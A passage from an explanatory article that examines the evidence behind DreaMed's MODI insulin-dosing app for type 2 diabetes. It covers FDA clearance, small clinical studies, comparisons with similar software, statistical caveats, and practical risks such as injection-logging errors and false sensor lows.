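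DreaMed also tested whether people could operate the system. After training and a break of at least an hour, 48 patients and caregivers and 15 healthcare professionals worked through simulated tasks. All the patients had type 1 diabetes and used pumps, and all the patients and caregivers had smartphones. MODI's users will include older people with type 2 diabetes who may never have used a dosing app, so DreaMed would have needed to repeat this kind of test with them.

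### What MODI's file would show

Neither The Jerusalem Post nor Pennic gives MODI's 510(k) number, predicate or product code, the three-letter label that the FDA uses to group similar devices. There also seems to be no public FDA summary for MODI. FDA rules let a company either file a summary for publication or promise to provide its safety and effectiveness information on request. DreaMed filed summaries in 2021 and 2023. If it chose the second option for MODI, a clinician can write to the company to request the information.

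MODI's product code is most likely QRX, which covers Smart Basal and BlueStar. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines QRX as software that calculates suggested insulin doses from CGM values or other relevant information. DreaMed's earlier code, QCC, fits less well because the FDA describes it as a pump adjustment calculator for healthcare professionals. Both codes fall under the regulation that DreaMed's De Novo created.

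A third candidate is NDC, a code for drug dose calculators that also appears in DreaMed's 2021 and 2023 files. NDC falls under a different regulation, so if the FDA cleared MODI only under that code, the special controls in the table above would not automatically apply.

The predicate would show which differences DreaMed had to justify. If the company chose endo.digital, it had to explain why removing the clinician raised no different questions of safety. If it chose Smart Basal, which already gave doses directly to patients, the main differences would be the addition of mealtime insulin and the lack of clinician setup.

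The evidence behind MODI might resemble what is in Smart Basal's file. Dexcom tested an early version of Smart Basal in 14 adults, with no control group. Patients could not yet see their doses in an app, so clinicians reviewed each recommendation and passed it on. They accepted 387 of the 401 recommendations without changes. Of the 14 they changed, 13 followed a temporary outage that cut off the system's data. They changed the other after a patient logged the same basal dose twice and the software recommended 0 units.

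A clinician caught that last error, but the product Dexcom went on to sell sends doses directly to patients. After the study, Dexcom revised the algorithm, particularly to handle user mistakes, and checked the changes in simulations. The FDA accepted this, and its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record for Smart Basal shows a decision 75 days after it received the application.

A summary for MODI should therefore answer several questions:

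- Did patients in the supporting study act on doses that no clinician had checked?
- How many of them took mealtime insulin, and how many had type 2 diabetes?
- Which sensors and insulins can patients use, and how much data does the algorithm need?
- Can a prescriber set a maximum dose?
- What does the labeling say about pregnancy, kidney disease, steroids and changes to other diabetes drugs?

MODI's summary might still omit the largest dose change the app can make at once. Smart Basal's summary gives an overall ceiling of 1 unit per kilogram and a limit of 90 days for each course of titration, but no maximum for a daily dose change. MODI's summary also could not include final results from the unfinished trial.

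The FDA's database record would also show whether the agency had authorized a predetermined change control plan, which describes future software changes and how the company will test them. The company can then make those changes without a new 510(k). Without an authorized plan, DreaMed would need a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as doubling the maximum dose increase. It could make minor changes without a new 510(k) if it reviewed and documented them. Both kinds of change can arrive as ordinary app updates, so a clinic that checks MODI's dosing limits should also record which software version they apply to.

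## What the clinical studies show

Since there seems to be no public FDA summary for MODI, the evidence that it works in patients comes mainly from one study of 45 people in Ljubljana, Slovenia. Everyone used the app, so the study can't show how they would have done without it. Other researchers have tested similar software in randomized trials, which assign people by chance to the software or to another way of setting doses. Those trials show that an algorithm can adjust insulin well, but they didn't test DreaMed's algorithm.

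### The Ljubljana study

DreaMed announced the results in March 2026:

- HbA1c fell by an average of 0.38 percentage points.
- In people who started above 8%, it fell by 0.88 points.
- In people who started with less than 70% time in range, time in range rose by 7.5 points, or about 1.8 hours a day.
- There were no reports of serious adverse events related to the device.

The release didn't give the number of participants or mention a control group. Andrej Janež, who led the study, presented it at a conference in Barcelona, and the diabetes information company Close Concerns covered his talk in *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026). According to these notes, the talk's title called it a "single arm feasibility study," so it had no control group. The study had 45 participants. A third had type 1 diabetes and used multiple daily injections, a third had type 2 and used multiple daily injections,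 and a third had type 2 and took only basal insulin.

A run-in of two to four weeks provided the baseline figures. Participants then received dose recommendations once a week for ten weeks, and the app could also send daily recommendations when needed. This schedule is the best public evidence of how often MODI changes doses, although the cleared version may work differently. Raising basal insulin from 10 units to 42 in ten weekly steps would require increases averaging about 15%.

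Close Concerns breaks down the HbA1c results by starting level:

| HbA1c at the start | Average before | Average after 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 7% to 8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| 8% or above | 8.8% | 7.9% |

If the three groups were the same size, the average fall would be 0.37 points, very close to DreaMed's 0.38. The fall of 0.88 may therefore come from only about 15 people.

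The 7.5-point gain in time in range comes from 21 people, fewer than half of the participants. Their average rose from 58% to 65%, and nearly all of the gain came from spending less time above 180 mg/dL, which fell from 39% to 32%. The other 24 participants had already reached the 70% goal. Neither DreaMed nor Close Concerns gives the change in time in range for those 24 or for the whole group.

### Lows, highs and missing log entries

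Across all 45 people, time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.7% to 2.7%, or from about 53 minutes a day to 39. Time below 54 barely changed, from 0.5% to 0.4%. The two kinds of regimen had different results:

| | Basal insulin only (15 people) | MDI (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 3.8% to 1.5% | 3.7% to 3.2% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.8% to 0.3% | No change |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 2.4% to 2.9% | 6.8% to 5.5% |

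People on basal insulin alone had fewer lows and slightly more very high readings. An app that lowered more doses than it raised would produce this pattern, though Close Concerns doesn't report the doses. Lowering doses helps people whose glucose runs low, but the usual complaint about basal insulin is that doses stay too low. This group spent only about 35 minutes a day above 250 mg/dL at the start, so their results are weak evidence of how MODI would treat someone who has just started on 10 units and needs 42.

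The group was also so small that a few people could account for the whole improvement. If three of the 15 people had gone from spending 13% of the time below 70 to spending 1.5%, and the other 12 hadn't changed, the average would have fallen by the same 2.3 points.

The MODI column combines 15 people with type 1 diabetes and 15 with type 2. The clearance covers only people with type 2, and no separate results for them are public. This gap is important because mealtime insulin is the clearest difference between MODI and Dexcom Smart Basal.

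Close Concerns describes adherence to the app's recommendations as generally high, but some of its figures seem inconsistent with that. Only about 10% of people on basal insulin alone, and 16% of those on MDI, logged at least 70% of their doses. Nearly a third of MDI users overrode fewer than 20% of the recommendations, so about two thirds overrode 20% or more. These figures come from notes on a talk and may contain mistakes. If they are right, the algorithm had incomplete dose logs for most participants, and participants chose many of their doses themselves. Participants still reported high satisfaction with the app.

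### What DreaMed registered

The Ljubljana study is probably the trial registered as NCT06966427. Both plans called for 45 people in the same three groups of 15, with a run-in of two to four weeks. Syfrah's copy of the registration lists University Medical Center Ljubljana as a site and gives the device's other name as "endo.digital (Modi algorithm)." But none of the published accounts gives a registration number, and some details differ.

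| | Registration, May 2025 | Study as presented, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomized, two groups | Single arm |
| Time on the app | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Sites | Ljubljana and Petah Tikva | Ljubljana only |

The researchers last updated that version of the record in May 2025 and may have changed the plan since. Only Ljubljana was recruiting then, which fits DreaMed's description of a single-site study.

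According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, both groups were to use the app, so even if the researchers did randomize participants, they had no control group on ordinary treatment. The algorithm would receive the time and size of each logged dose for one group, and only the time for the other. Participants would not know which group they were in.

Close Concerns reports no comparison between patients who log both the dose and time of each injection and patients who log only the time, though one would be worth publishing. Suppose the plan calls for 10 units at dinner, but the patient injects 6 because the meal is small. An algorithm that receives only the time may use 10 units in its calculation and misestimate how well the dose worked. If the two groups did equally well, patients might be able to log their injections with a single tap.

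The trial's main outcome was the change in time below 54 mg/dL between the last two weeks of the run-in and the last two weeks on the app. This is presumably the "primary safety endpoint" that DreaMed said the study met. The drop from 0.5% to 0.4% of the time is reassuring, but the study was designed mainly to check safety over a few weeks, not to measure how much the app improves glucose.

### A small study in type 1 diabetes

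DreaMed's other recent study tested advice sent directly to patients with type 1 diabetes. *Decision Support Tool for Self-Management of Insulin Dosing in Type 1 Diabetes* (Nimri, Weizman Demri and colleagues, 2026) reported on 16 young adults who used MDI and a CGM. DreaMed's Eran Atlas and Moshe Phillip were co-authors. The abstract doesn't call the app MODI, but the software did the same job, sending titration recommendations to participants' phones every two weeks for 12 weeks after a four-week run-in.

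Median HbA1c fell from 7.5% to 7.1%, which corresponds to a drop of about 11 mg/dL in average glucose. Time in range rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points, or about 50 minutes a day, but the change varied widely between people (standard deviation 7.3 points). An ordinary 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 7.4, so it just includes no change. The abstract reports the gain as statistically significant (P = 0.039), perhaps because the researchers used a different test.

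Time with blood sugar below 54 mg/dL rose from 0.9% to 1.12%, or from 13 minutes a day to 16. With only 16 people in the study, this could be a small real increase or chance. Those 16 are the people who completed the study, and the abstract doesn't give the number who started. If some people dropped out because of low blood sugar or bad advice, leaving them out would make the app look better.

### MODIUS, the unfinished trial

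DreaMed plans to enroll 102 people in MODIUS (NCT07599982), its current and largest trial of MODI, at three clinics, in Albany, Austin and Sandy City, Utah. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, participants spend two weeks on standard therapy and then 13 weeks using MODI, with no control group.

DreaMed first registered MODIUS in May 2026 as a study of 36 people with type 1 diabetes only, according to Syfrah. It later nearly tripled the study's size, added people with type 2 and raised the age limit from 75 to 80. The original plan suggests that DreaMed started MODIUS to support a later application for type 1 and didn't need it for the type 2 clearance.

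The timing makes it very unlikely that the FDA relied on MODIUS. The trial wasn't yet recruiting in mid-May, so nobody could have completed the 15 weeks much before the end of August, about a month before DreaMed announced the clearance on 28 September. TrialX, a clinical trial listing site, lists MODIUS as recruiting, and DreaMed expected to finish it in January 2027.

The Ljubljana study is a more plausible basis for the clearance. DreaMed had the results six months earlier, and 30 of the participants had type 2 diabetes, split between the two regimens the FDA cleared. But neither Pennic nor The Jerusalem Post names a trial behind the decision, and the FDA has cleared other dosing software with little or no new clinical evidence.

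MODIUS will compare time below 54 mg/dL in the standard-therapy phase and in the four weeks before the week-12 visit, so it should give a better estimate of short-term lows than the Ljubljana study did. The change in HbA1c is a secondary outcome. The trial has no control group, so it won't show how much of any improvement in glucose comes from the app.

DreaMed's older trials don't fill that gap. BioSpace's *New FDA Clearance Paves The Way to Optimization of Insulin Pump Therapy* describes a completed randomized trial that compared Advisor Pro with expert physicians in 112 people. At that time, Advisor Pro advised clinicians on pump settings, so the trial didn't test it in patients who inject and act on its advice alone. According to Yale New Haven Health's *DreaMed Diabetes Launches Evaluation of a New Treatment Platform* (2021), a later project was to follow 100 patients from a children's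 diabetes clinic for six months to study workflow, satisfaction and finances.

### What similar software did in randomized trials

Three randomized trials have tested other insulin-adjusting software. The figures below come from the University of Virginia, NICE and Epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025).

| Software | People and length | Comparison | Main result | Hypoglycemia |
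|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia algorithm with a CGM | 30 people with type 2 on basal insulin; 16 weeks | Patients who adjusted doses from their own glucose checks | Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3%, against 50.2% to 55.3% | The university's announcement gives no figures |
| d-Nav, handheld version | 181 people with type 2 on insulin; 6 months | Professional support alone | HbA1c fell by 1.0 points, against 0.3 | Similar frequency in both groups |
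| Hospital AI system | 149 inpatients with type 2; 5 days | Senior endocrinology physicians | Time in range was 76.4%, against 73.6% | No significant difference in adverse events |

The largest effect was in the Virginia trial, where time in range rose by 21.2 points with the algorithm and by 5.1 without it. The difference of 16.1 points is about 3.9 hours a day, which is a large effect for one daily injection. But the trial had only 30 people, and Novo Nordisk, which makes the insulin they used, funded it. The researchers want longer, larger trials to confirm the result.

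The d-Nav trial, which NICE reviewed, is probably the best guide of the three to whether an app of this kind helps people at home, although it tested the handheld device rather than the phone app. Bergenstal and colleagues (2019) gave both groups professional support, so the difference in results came mainly from the device. HbA1c fell by 0.7 percentage points more with d-Nav, equivalent to about 20 mg/dL in average glucose. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.0 points, so even the low end is a worthwhile gain.

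Ying and colleagues (2025) compared the hospital system with a much tougher standard, senior specialists who could adjust doses over five consecutive days. They ran a noninferiority trial to test whether the software was at most slightly worse than the specialists, having set the acceptable loss at up to 6 points of time in range. Time in range was 2.7 points higher with the software, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. This met the standard for noninferiority but didn't show that the software was better than the specialists.

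Results from a hospital ward don't carry over easily to a patient's home. Ward staff can make sure patients get their injections and can treat low blood sugar within minutes. Five days is also barely long enough for glucose to settle after one change in basal insulin. Epocrates reports that physicians were highly satisfied with the system, but a patient using MODI has no physician checking its output.

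### Why 1.8 hours and 3.9 hours don't compare

DreaMed's 1.8 hours a day and Virginia's 3.9 aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Virginia's algorithm is twice as good. DreaMed's figure is the improvement over time in 21 selected people, while Virginia's is the extra improvement over a control group. Measured as improvement over time, Virginia's figure would be 21.2 points, or 5.1 hours a day.

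DreaMed's figure can't be compared directly with Virginia's because DreaMed's study had no control group. If the 21 people in Ljubljana would have gained 5.1 points without the app, as Virginia's controls did, the app added 2.4 points, or about 35 minutes a day. If they would have gained nothing, it added the full 1.8 hours, and if they would have got worse, it added more.

The trials also enrolled different patients. Everyone in the Virginia trial had type 2 diabetes and took a single basal insulin, degludec. In Ljubljana, two thirds of participants used multiple daily injections (MDI), which are much harder to adjust, and a third had type 1. The Virginia trial also lasted six weeks longer, and its participants started with a slightly lower time in range, which left more room to improve.

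In Ljubljana, HbA1c fell by an average of 0.38 points, but a fall of about that size can happen without any dosing software. In the d-Nav trial, it fell by 0.3 points in the group without the device. Control groups often improve because people in trials get extra attention and know that someone will look at their results. The Ljubljana and d-Nav groups had different patients and lengths of treatment, so subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake.

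None of the British studies of d-Nav had a control group, which can make results look larger. According to NICE, Harper and colleagues (2018) found that HbA1c fell by 2.3 points, from 9.4% to 7.1%, in 246 people. That is more than three times the advantage d-Nav had over the control group in the randomized trial. Part of the difference may be real, because these people started with higher HbA1c and used the device for an average of 2.8 years. But the study included only people who had used d-Nav for more than 19.5 months without a long break in their dose records, so it left out anyone who gave up sooner.

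Donnelly and colleagues (2015) reported that average HbA1c fell from 9.2% to 7.5% among the 94 people who completed their pilot study, out of 122 who started. If the 28 who withdrew did not improve, the average fall across all 122 participants was 1.3 percentage points instead of 1.7.

### How much the sensor does by itself

A CGM can improve glucose without dosing software, because people see what a meal or a walk does to their readings. FreeDM2, a British trial from the sensor maker Abbott, tested this in 303 people with type 2 diabetes who took basal insulin along with other drugs. Close Concerns reports that over four months, time in range rose from 40% to 54% with a FreeStyle Libre 3 sensor and from 42% to 45% with finger pricks. The sensor's advantage was about 10 percentage points, or 2.5 hours a day.

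Insulin doses didn't differ significantly between the groups, so higher doses don't explain the sensor group's result. In the first four months, people with sensors were more likely to choose healthier food and did 12 more minutes of light activity a day. Both differences had disappeared by eight months, although time in range was still 60% with sensors and 50% without.

This makes the Virginia result harder to interpret. One group had an algorithm and a CGM to guide its doses, while the other relied on its own glucose checks, so some of the 16.1-point difference may come from the sensor. The algorithm alone could have contributed considerably less than 3.9 hours a day, though subtracting FreeDM2's 10 points would be too crude because the patients and treatments differed.

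The same problem could affect the Ljubljana study. The registered trial required participants to wear a FreeStyle Libre sensor, but its entry criteria don't specify whether they had to be accustomed to one already. For people new to a CGM, only the first part of the benefit from wearing it would appear during a run-in of two to four weeks. The rest would appear while they were using the app, and DreaMed's before-and-after figures would include it in the app's apparent effect.

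AID-BIT, another University of Virginia trial, tested CGM-based dosing in both of its groups, with a total of 16 adults with type 2 diabetes on basal insulin. One group briefly wore a pump whose algorithm found a suitable basal dose, then went back to injections at that dose. The pump raised time in range by about 20 percentage points, to 67%, with no increase in time below range. The control group, whose basal insulin was titrated using CGM data, did about as well once both groups were injecting. The trial was far too small to prove that the two methods are equal, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from adjusting the dose often, using good data, and that the particular algorithm may matter less.

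### Regression to the mean

DreaMed's largest HbA1c result, the 0.88-point fall in people who started above 8%, is also hard to attribute entirely to the app, because HbA1c varies from test to test. Someone whose HbA1c is usually 7.8% might test at 8.2% after a month of holidays and a bad cold. That person would join the "above 8%" group and probably score lower next time, whatever the app did. Someone who is usually at 8.2% but happens to test at 7.8% would be left out, so the group contains too many people whose HbA1c was unusually high for them at the start.

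Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a simple formula estimates its size:

expected second result = group average + r × (first result − group average)

Here r is the correlation between two tests on the same people. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position in the group and lower if they move around. If the three HbA1c groups in Ljubljana were equal in size, the overall average at the start was about 7.5%. With an r of 0.8, chosen for illustration, people who averaged 8.8% on the first test would be expected to average 7.5 + 0.8 × 1.3, or about 8.5%, on the second, a fall of 0.26 points without any treatment effect.

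| HbA1c at the start | Change in the study | Change expected from regression alone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7% | Up 0.1 | Up 0.24 |
| 7% to 8% | Down 0.3 | None |
| 8% or above | Down 0.88 | Down 0.26 |

On these assumptions, regression to the mean accounts for about 30% of the fall in the highest group, leaving about 0.6 points unexplained. If the correlation were 0.6, it would account for 0.52 points, more than half of the fall. Regression doesn't explain the fall in the middle group, so something else probably lowered HbA1c too, perhaps the app, the sensor or the extra attention.

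The 7.5-point rise in time in range has the same weakness, because DreaMed selected those 21 people for their low starting value. If the researchers chose them using the same two weeks of data that served as the baseline, some were just having a bad fortnight. The average HbA1c fall of 0.38 points is less affected because it covers everyone, and the registered trial accepted people with any HbA1c up to 11%.

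MODIUS will be more exposed to regression to the mean because it admits only people with an HbA1c above 7.5%. Some will qualify on an unusually high test, so the trial's average HbA1c could fall even if MODI does nothing. A second HbA1c test before the app starts would remove much of this effect. A randomized control group would account for it more fully, because regression would affect both groups about equally.

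### Why small studies can't measure severe hypoglycemia

Severe hypoglycemia is the most dangerous harm a dosing app can cause, and no study of DreaMed's app is large enough to show how often it happens.

If n people use the app and nobody has a severe low, the highest true risk p that is still plausible at the usual 95% limit solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 100 people, p is about 3%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of people.

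| Group, if nobody had a severe low | People | Risk could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 study | 16 | 17% |
| People with type 2 in Ljubljana | 30 | 10% |
| Everyone in Ljubljana | 45 | 6% |
| MODIUS, if it enrolls as planned | 102 | 2.9% |
| Large study, for comparison | 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits apply only to the length of each study. A 2.9% risk over the 13 weeks of MODIUS would be about 11% over a year, or roughly one user in nine. Even if MODIUS finishes without a single severe low, it couldn't rule out a yearly risk that high. The true risk may be far lower, but a trial of this size can't show that.

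Even the assumption that the Ljubljana study had no severe lows is uncertain. DreaMed reported no *device-related* serious adverse events, but there may have been others that the investigators blamed on something else, such as a patient forgetting a logged injection and taking it again. Close Concerns also gives an average of 0.5 "severe hypoglycemia events" a week during the run-in and says the number didn't change. If each participant had needed another person's help for a low 0.5 times a week, the group would have had more than 20 such lows every week. The term almost certainly refers to sensor readings below 54 mg/dL, but DreaMed should publish the definition and the count.

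Moderate-sized randomized trials have the same difficulty. Suppose 2% of people on ordinary treatment have a severe low in six months. In a trial like the d-Nav one, with about 90 people in each group, that would be about two people in the control group. If the device doubled the risk, about four people using it would have a severe low, and that difference could easily be chance. The similar frequency of hypoglycemia in the two groups of that trial is reassuring about ordinary lows, which are much more common, but it is little evidence about severe ones.

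Researchers therefore use time below 54 mg/dL as a substitute. A sensor can measure it in every participant, so it can reveal a problem even in a fairly small trial. It can still miss a rare, severe event. If one person in a 45-person trial spends three hours below 54 mg/dL on a single night and ends up in the hospital, the group's two-week average rises by less than 0.02 percentage points.

The trials also underrepresent the people most likely to have severe lows. The registered version of the Ljubljana trial excluded anyone who doesn't feel hypoglycemia coming on, and MODIUS excludes anyone with more than one severe low in the previous six months. The indication Pennic reports has neither exclusion, so severe lows could be more common among MODI's users than in its trials.

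## Prescribing the app and catching its errors

When a patient's glucose is still high on daily insulin, a family doctor can now prescribe a dosing app to adjust the doses, automated insulin delivery to adjust the doses and replace the injections, or once-weekly insulin to reduce the number of injections. These solve different problems, so the doctor first has to find out why the patient's glucose is high.

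### App, pump or weekly insulin

| | MODI | Automated insulin delivery | Once-weekly basal insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The planned doses | The insulin supply, every few minutes | Basal injections fall from 365 a year to 52 |
| What the patient still does | Injects, logs doses and wears a sensor | Wears a pump and sensor, replaces supplies and usually announces meals | Injects weekly, plus any mealtime doses |
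| Best suited to | Steady glucose that is too high | Glucose that swings from night to night | Daily injections the patient forgets or dislikes |
| Main weakness | Errors in the dose log | Equipment that can fail | An overdose that lasts a week or more |

Anna, from the earlier example, suits an app better than Ben does. Her overnight glucose is high but fairly steady, so one larger dose can improve most nights. Ben's overnight glucose swings between high and dangerously low, so no single basal dose is right for all his nights. A pump can cut his insulin when his glucose is falling and add more when it is rising. But if his glucose swings because he forgets injections, a weekly insulin might be enough.

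Pumps also have more evidence in type 2 diabetes. The FDA reviewed a 13-week study of 289 adults before clearing the first automated pump system for type 2, whereas 30 people with type 2 used MODI in Ljubljana.

Patients have to do more to use a pump, however. The *Safety Information* for the twiist pump rules out anyone who can't or won't test blood glucose as advised, keep up their self-care skills, or see their healthcare provider regularly. It lists carbohydrate counting as preferred but not required. The pump, which the FDA cleared for type 2 in October 2026, takes only two rapid-acting insulins, Humalog and NovoLog, at standard strength. Pump users have no long-acting insulin in the body, so a blocked tube can leave them short of insulin within hours.

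Large doses are another practical obstacle. Someone who needs 160 units a day would empty a 200-unit pump reservoir in 30 hours, when users normally expect it to last two or three days. Manufacturers are trying to reduce the work users do at meals. Bellini describes a study in which 24 adults used MiniMed's Vivera algorithm with and without announcing meals, but all of them had type 1 diabetes.

Weekly insulin is the simplest of the three for the patient. The FDA approved Eli Lilly's efsitora in September 2026. A month later it approved another weekly insulin, Awiqli, for children aged 10 and over with type 2 diabetes, according to Novo Nordisk's *Novo's Awiqli® receives FDA approval as the first and only once-weekly insulin* (2026). A relative or visiting nurse can give one injection a week much more easily than seven. But someone still has to find the right dose, and a mistake lasts longer.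 If a person on daily insulin has low blood sugar on Tuesday, they can inject less that night, but a person who injected a week's supply on Monday has to eat extra carbohydrate and check glucose closely for days.

A patient probably can't combine weekly insulin with MODI. DreaMed's current trial, MODIUS, requires anyone already on insulin to take one basal injection a day, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva. DreaMed's *endo.digital Platform HCP User Manual* (2023), written for clinicians who use the company's earlier product, lists ten long-acting insulins and combinations, none of them weekly, and warns that using an unlisted insulin could cause harm.

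A patient on 42 units of daily insulin would need roughly 294 units of a weekly insulin. Software built for daily insulin could treat that injection as a sevenfold overdose followed by six missed doses. A patient who switches to a weekly insulin should stop using MODI unless the app's instructions name that product.

### Whom to start

The best candidate for MODI takes an insulin the app supports, injects and logs it reliably, already wears a sensor, and has high glucose mainly because the doses are too low. The person should also be able to recognize and treat low glucose, and reach the clinic if something goes wrong.

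MODI's instructions for use don't appear to be public. Pennic reports that the app is indicated for any adult with type 2 diabetes who injects basal insulin. The entry criteria for the MODIUS trial are a more cautious guide to prescribing, though they are not the product's label. The reasons in the table are inferred from how insulin and dosing software work.

| MODIUS excludes people with | Why it matters for a dosing app |
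|---|---|
| Premixed or NPH insulin in the past 3 months | A premix ties two insulins together, and NPH peaks hours after the injection |
| Pregnancy, breastfeeding or plans to become pregnant | Insulin needs change quickly and glucose goals are tighter |
| Steroid tablets or injections in the past 2 weeks, or planned | Insulin needs rise and then fall again |
| More than one severe low in 6 months | Another is more likely |
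| Diabetic ketoacidosis or a hyperosmolar crisis in 6 months | Too little insulin could cause another emergency |
| Unstable heart disease, or a heart attack, stent or bypass in 12 months | A severe low puts extra strain on the heart |
| Unstable or end-stage kidney disease | Insulin stays in the body longer |
| More than 128 units of basal insulin a day, or 79 in one mealtime injection | A small percentage change is many units |

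A serious shortage of insulin can cause ketoacidosis, in which the blood turns acidic, or hyperosmolar crisis, in which very high glucose causes severe dehydration. Both are medical emergencies.

Some of the other criteria are there more to help the trial measure an effect than to benefit patients. MODIUS requires an HbA1c between 7.5% and 12%, which leaves room for a measurable improvement, and excludes people whose blood disorders or recent transfusions would distort the test. A clinician could still consider the app for someone with an unreliable HbA1c but would have to judge the results by CGM.

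The limit of 128 basal units is high. Even at the trial's maximum body weight of 440 pounds (about 200 kilograms), 128 units is 0.64 units per kilogram, so everyone at the dose limit is above the 0.5 units per kilogram at which guidelines suggest looking for overbasalization. The app can raise basal insulin further, so before prescribing it to such a patient, the clinician should check whether the real problem is meals.

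According to the 2023 manual, the earlier algorithm doesn't calculate recommendations for set mealtime doses like those in MODIUS, so the clinician has to write them, although another page of the manual gives limits for changing these doses. Adjusting set mealtime doses automatically may therefore be one of MODI's newer features. A prescriber whose patient takes mealtime insulin could ask DreaMed how many people with type 2 diabetes have used this feature.

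Hypoglycemia unawareness, in which a person no longer feels low blood sugar coming on, calls for particular caution. The earlier algorithm did not account for it, or for a person's age or history of severe lows. A clinician who reviewed each plan could make up for that, but with MODI the clinician's main chance to do so is when deciding whether to prescribe the app.

### Errors in the injection log

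The sensor records glucose automatically, but in MODIUS the patient logs each injection by hand. Most participants in the Ljubljana study seem to have logged too few injections. The effect of a wrong entry depends on the type of error.

An injection that the patient takes but doesn't log makes insulin look stronger than it is. If someone forgets to log 6 units of rapid-acting insulin at bedtime and goes low at 2 a.m., the record shows only the basal dose. The software may then cut basal insulin, which didn't cause the low. The chart shows a steep fall in glucose with no meal dose or correction logged before it. The patient should add the missing entry, if the app allows it, before accepting a new plan.

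A double entry makes the patient appear to have taken twice as much insulin. In Dexcom's study of Smart Basal, one duplicate caused the software to recommend 0 units. Two identical doses a few minutes apart are the obvious sign. The patient should make sure the second entry wasn't a real injection before deleting it. If it was real, they need to check their glucose through the night and call for advice.

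Missed injections are harder to handle because a blank in the log can mean that the patient skipped the dose or only forgot to record it. When the log has no basal data, DreaMed Diabetes' earlier software counts the planned dose as taken. The manual is unclear about whether this applies to a single blank night or only to a log with no basal entries. If MODI fills single blanks this way, a patient who skips doses and correctly leaves them blank will appear to have taken them all. Prescribers should ask how to record a dose of zero.

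A connected pen, which records the size and time of each injection, would prevent many of these errors. The earlier software accepts data from such pens. Their records can't confirm that the insulin went under the skin, but they are more reliable than memory. MiniMed (2026) reported that people with type 1 diabetes who responded more often to alerts from Smart MDI, its system for people who inject, had better glucose levels. The alerts may not have caused this, since people who answer them may also be more careful about everything else.

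### Three skipped injections in ten

The most dangerous log is one that falsely shows every dose as taken. Suppose a person's plan correctly calls for 30 units of basal insulin a night, which would keep fasting glucose at about 120 mg/dL if taken every night. The person skips three injections in ten but logs all ten, perhaps by tapping "done" out of habit. The average dose is only 21 units a night.

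This example assumes, as Anna and Ben's did, that each unit changes fasting glucose by 5 mg/dL. The missing 9 units raise average fasting glucose to 165 mg/dL. Because the log shows full treatment, the software recommends more insulin. MODI's limit on each dose change isn't public, so this example uses the 20% limit from DreaMed's earlier product.

| Planned dose | Injections taken | Average units a night | Average fasting glucose |
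|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units | 7 in 10 | 21 | 165 mg/dL |
| 36 units | 7 in 10 | 25 | 144 mg/dL |
| 43 units | 7 in 10 | 30 | 120 mg/dL |
| 43 units | All | 43 | 55 mg/dL |

After two increases, the average glucose is on target and the software stops changing the dose. With weekly recommendations, as in Ljubljana, that takes about two weeks. Then the person starts taking every injection, perhaps because a daughter moves in or they buy a pillbox with an alarm. The dose is now 13 units, or 43%, too high, and fasting glucose falls towards 55 mg/dL within a few days. The actual fall could be smaller, because the body releases some glucose as levels drop, but skipping dinner would make it larger.

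For a person who skips a share s of injections, the excess once they take them all is

excess = s ÷ (1 − s)

The danger grows faster than the number of missed injections. Skipping one injection in ten leads to an excess dose of 11%, skipping two to 25%, and skipping five to 100%.

The person may have episodes of low blood sugar even without a change of habit. If the skipped nights fall at random, the chance of taking seven injections in a row is about 8%, so a fully treated week will happen every few months. An unexplained low after several good days is a warning, and software that reacts to it would stop raising the dose before it reached 43 units. DreaMed's earlier algorithm makes no recommendation when someone who injects has had low blood sugar for a significant time with no known reason. That product notifies the clinician, who can investigate.

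Correct logging may not fully solve the problem. The earlier software analyzes the insulin actually taken but calculates each change as a percentage of the planned dose. If it calculated that this person needed 20% more, it would add 20% to the planned 30 units, not to the 21 the person was taking.

Pharmacy refills offer an independent check on the patient's dose log. A standard box of five pens holds 1,500 units. At 30 units a night plus 2 to prime the needle, it lasts 47 days, but for someone who skips three nights in ten it lasts 67. A patient whose log is perfect but who refills three weeks late is probably missing doses.

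Once the clinician discovers the problem, waiting for the app to correct it would be a mistake, because a 20% cut takes the dose from 43 units to 34, still 4 too many, and a second cut may be a week or more away. In this example the clinician can go straight back to 30 units. In practice no one knows the true requirement, so it is usually safest to start from the average dose the person was really taking and increase it carefully. The same applies when someone is admitted to a hospital, where nurses may otherwise give the full dose shown in the app.

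### False lows from the sensor

When people sleep on a sensor, the pressure can squeeze fluid away from the filament and make glucose look low, which clinicians call a compression low. The trace typically drops sharply, stays down while the person lies still, and recovers soon after they roll over, without food. A real low usually develops more gradually and lasts until the person eats or the liver releases glucose.

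Under the invented rule in Ben's example, the software cuts basal insulin if more than 10% of overnight readings are below 70. Two hours of false lows on each of five nights out of 14 would make up 12% of the readings between midnight and 6 a.m. The software would then cut the dose from 30 units to 27 for a person whose true glucose was 140 all night, and might cut it again after the next two weeks. The harm is slow, but the patient could spend months with high glucose while the app lowers the dose.

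A finger-prick test during the alarm shows whether the low is real. Abbott's *FreeStyle Libre CGM systems comparison guide* requires one whenever readings or alarms don't match symptoms, and when the "Check Blood Glucose" symbol appears in the first 12 hours of wear. If the person can't test, they should treat the low as real, because an unnecessary glass of juice does far less harm than an ignored low. Wearing the next sensor on the other arm or sleeping on the other side may stop the pattern.

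The finger-prick result might help the software too. DreaMed's earlier algorithm can exclude values that are physically implausible or where the meter reading conflicts with the sensor's, but the patient would need to know whether MODI accepts meter readings.

### Changes in the patient's health

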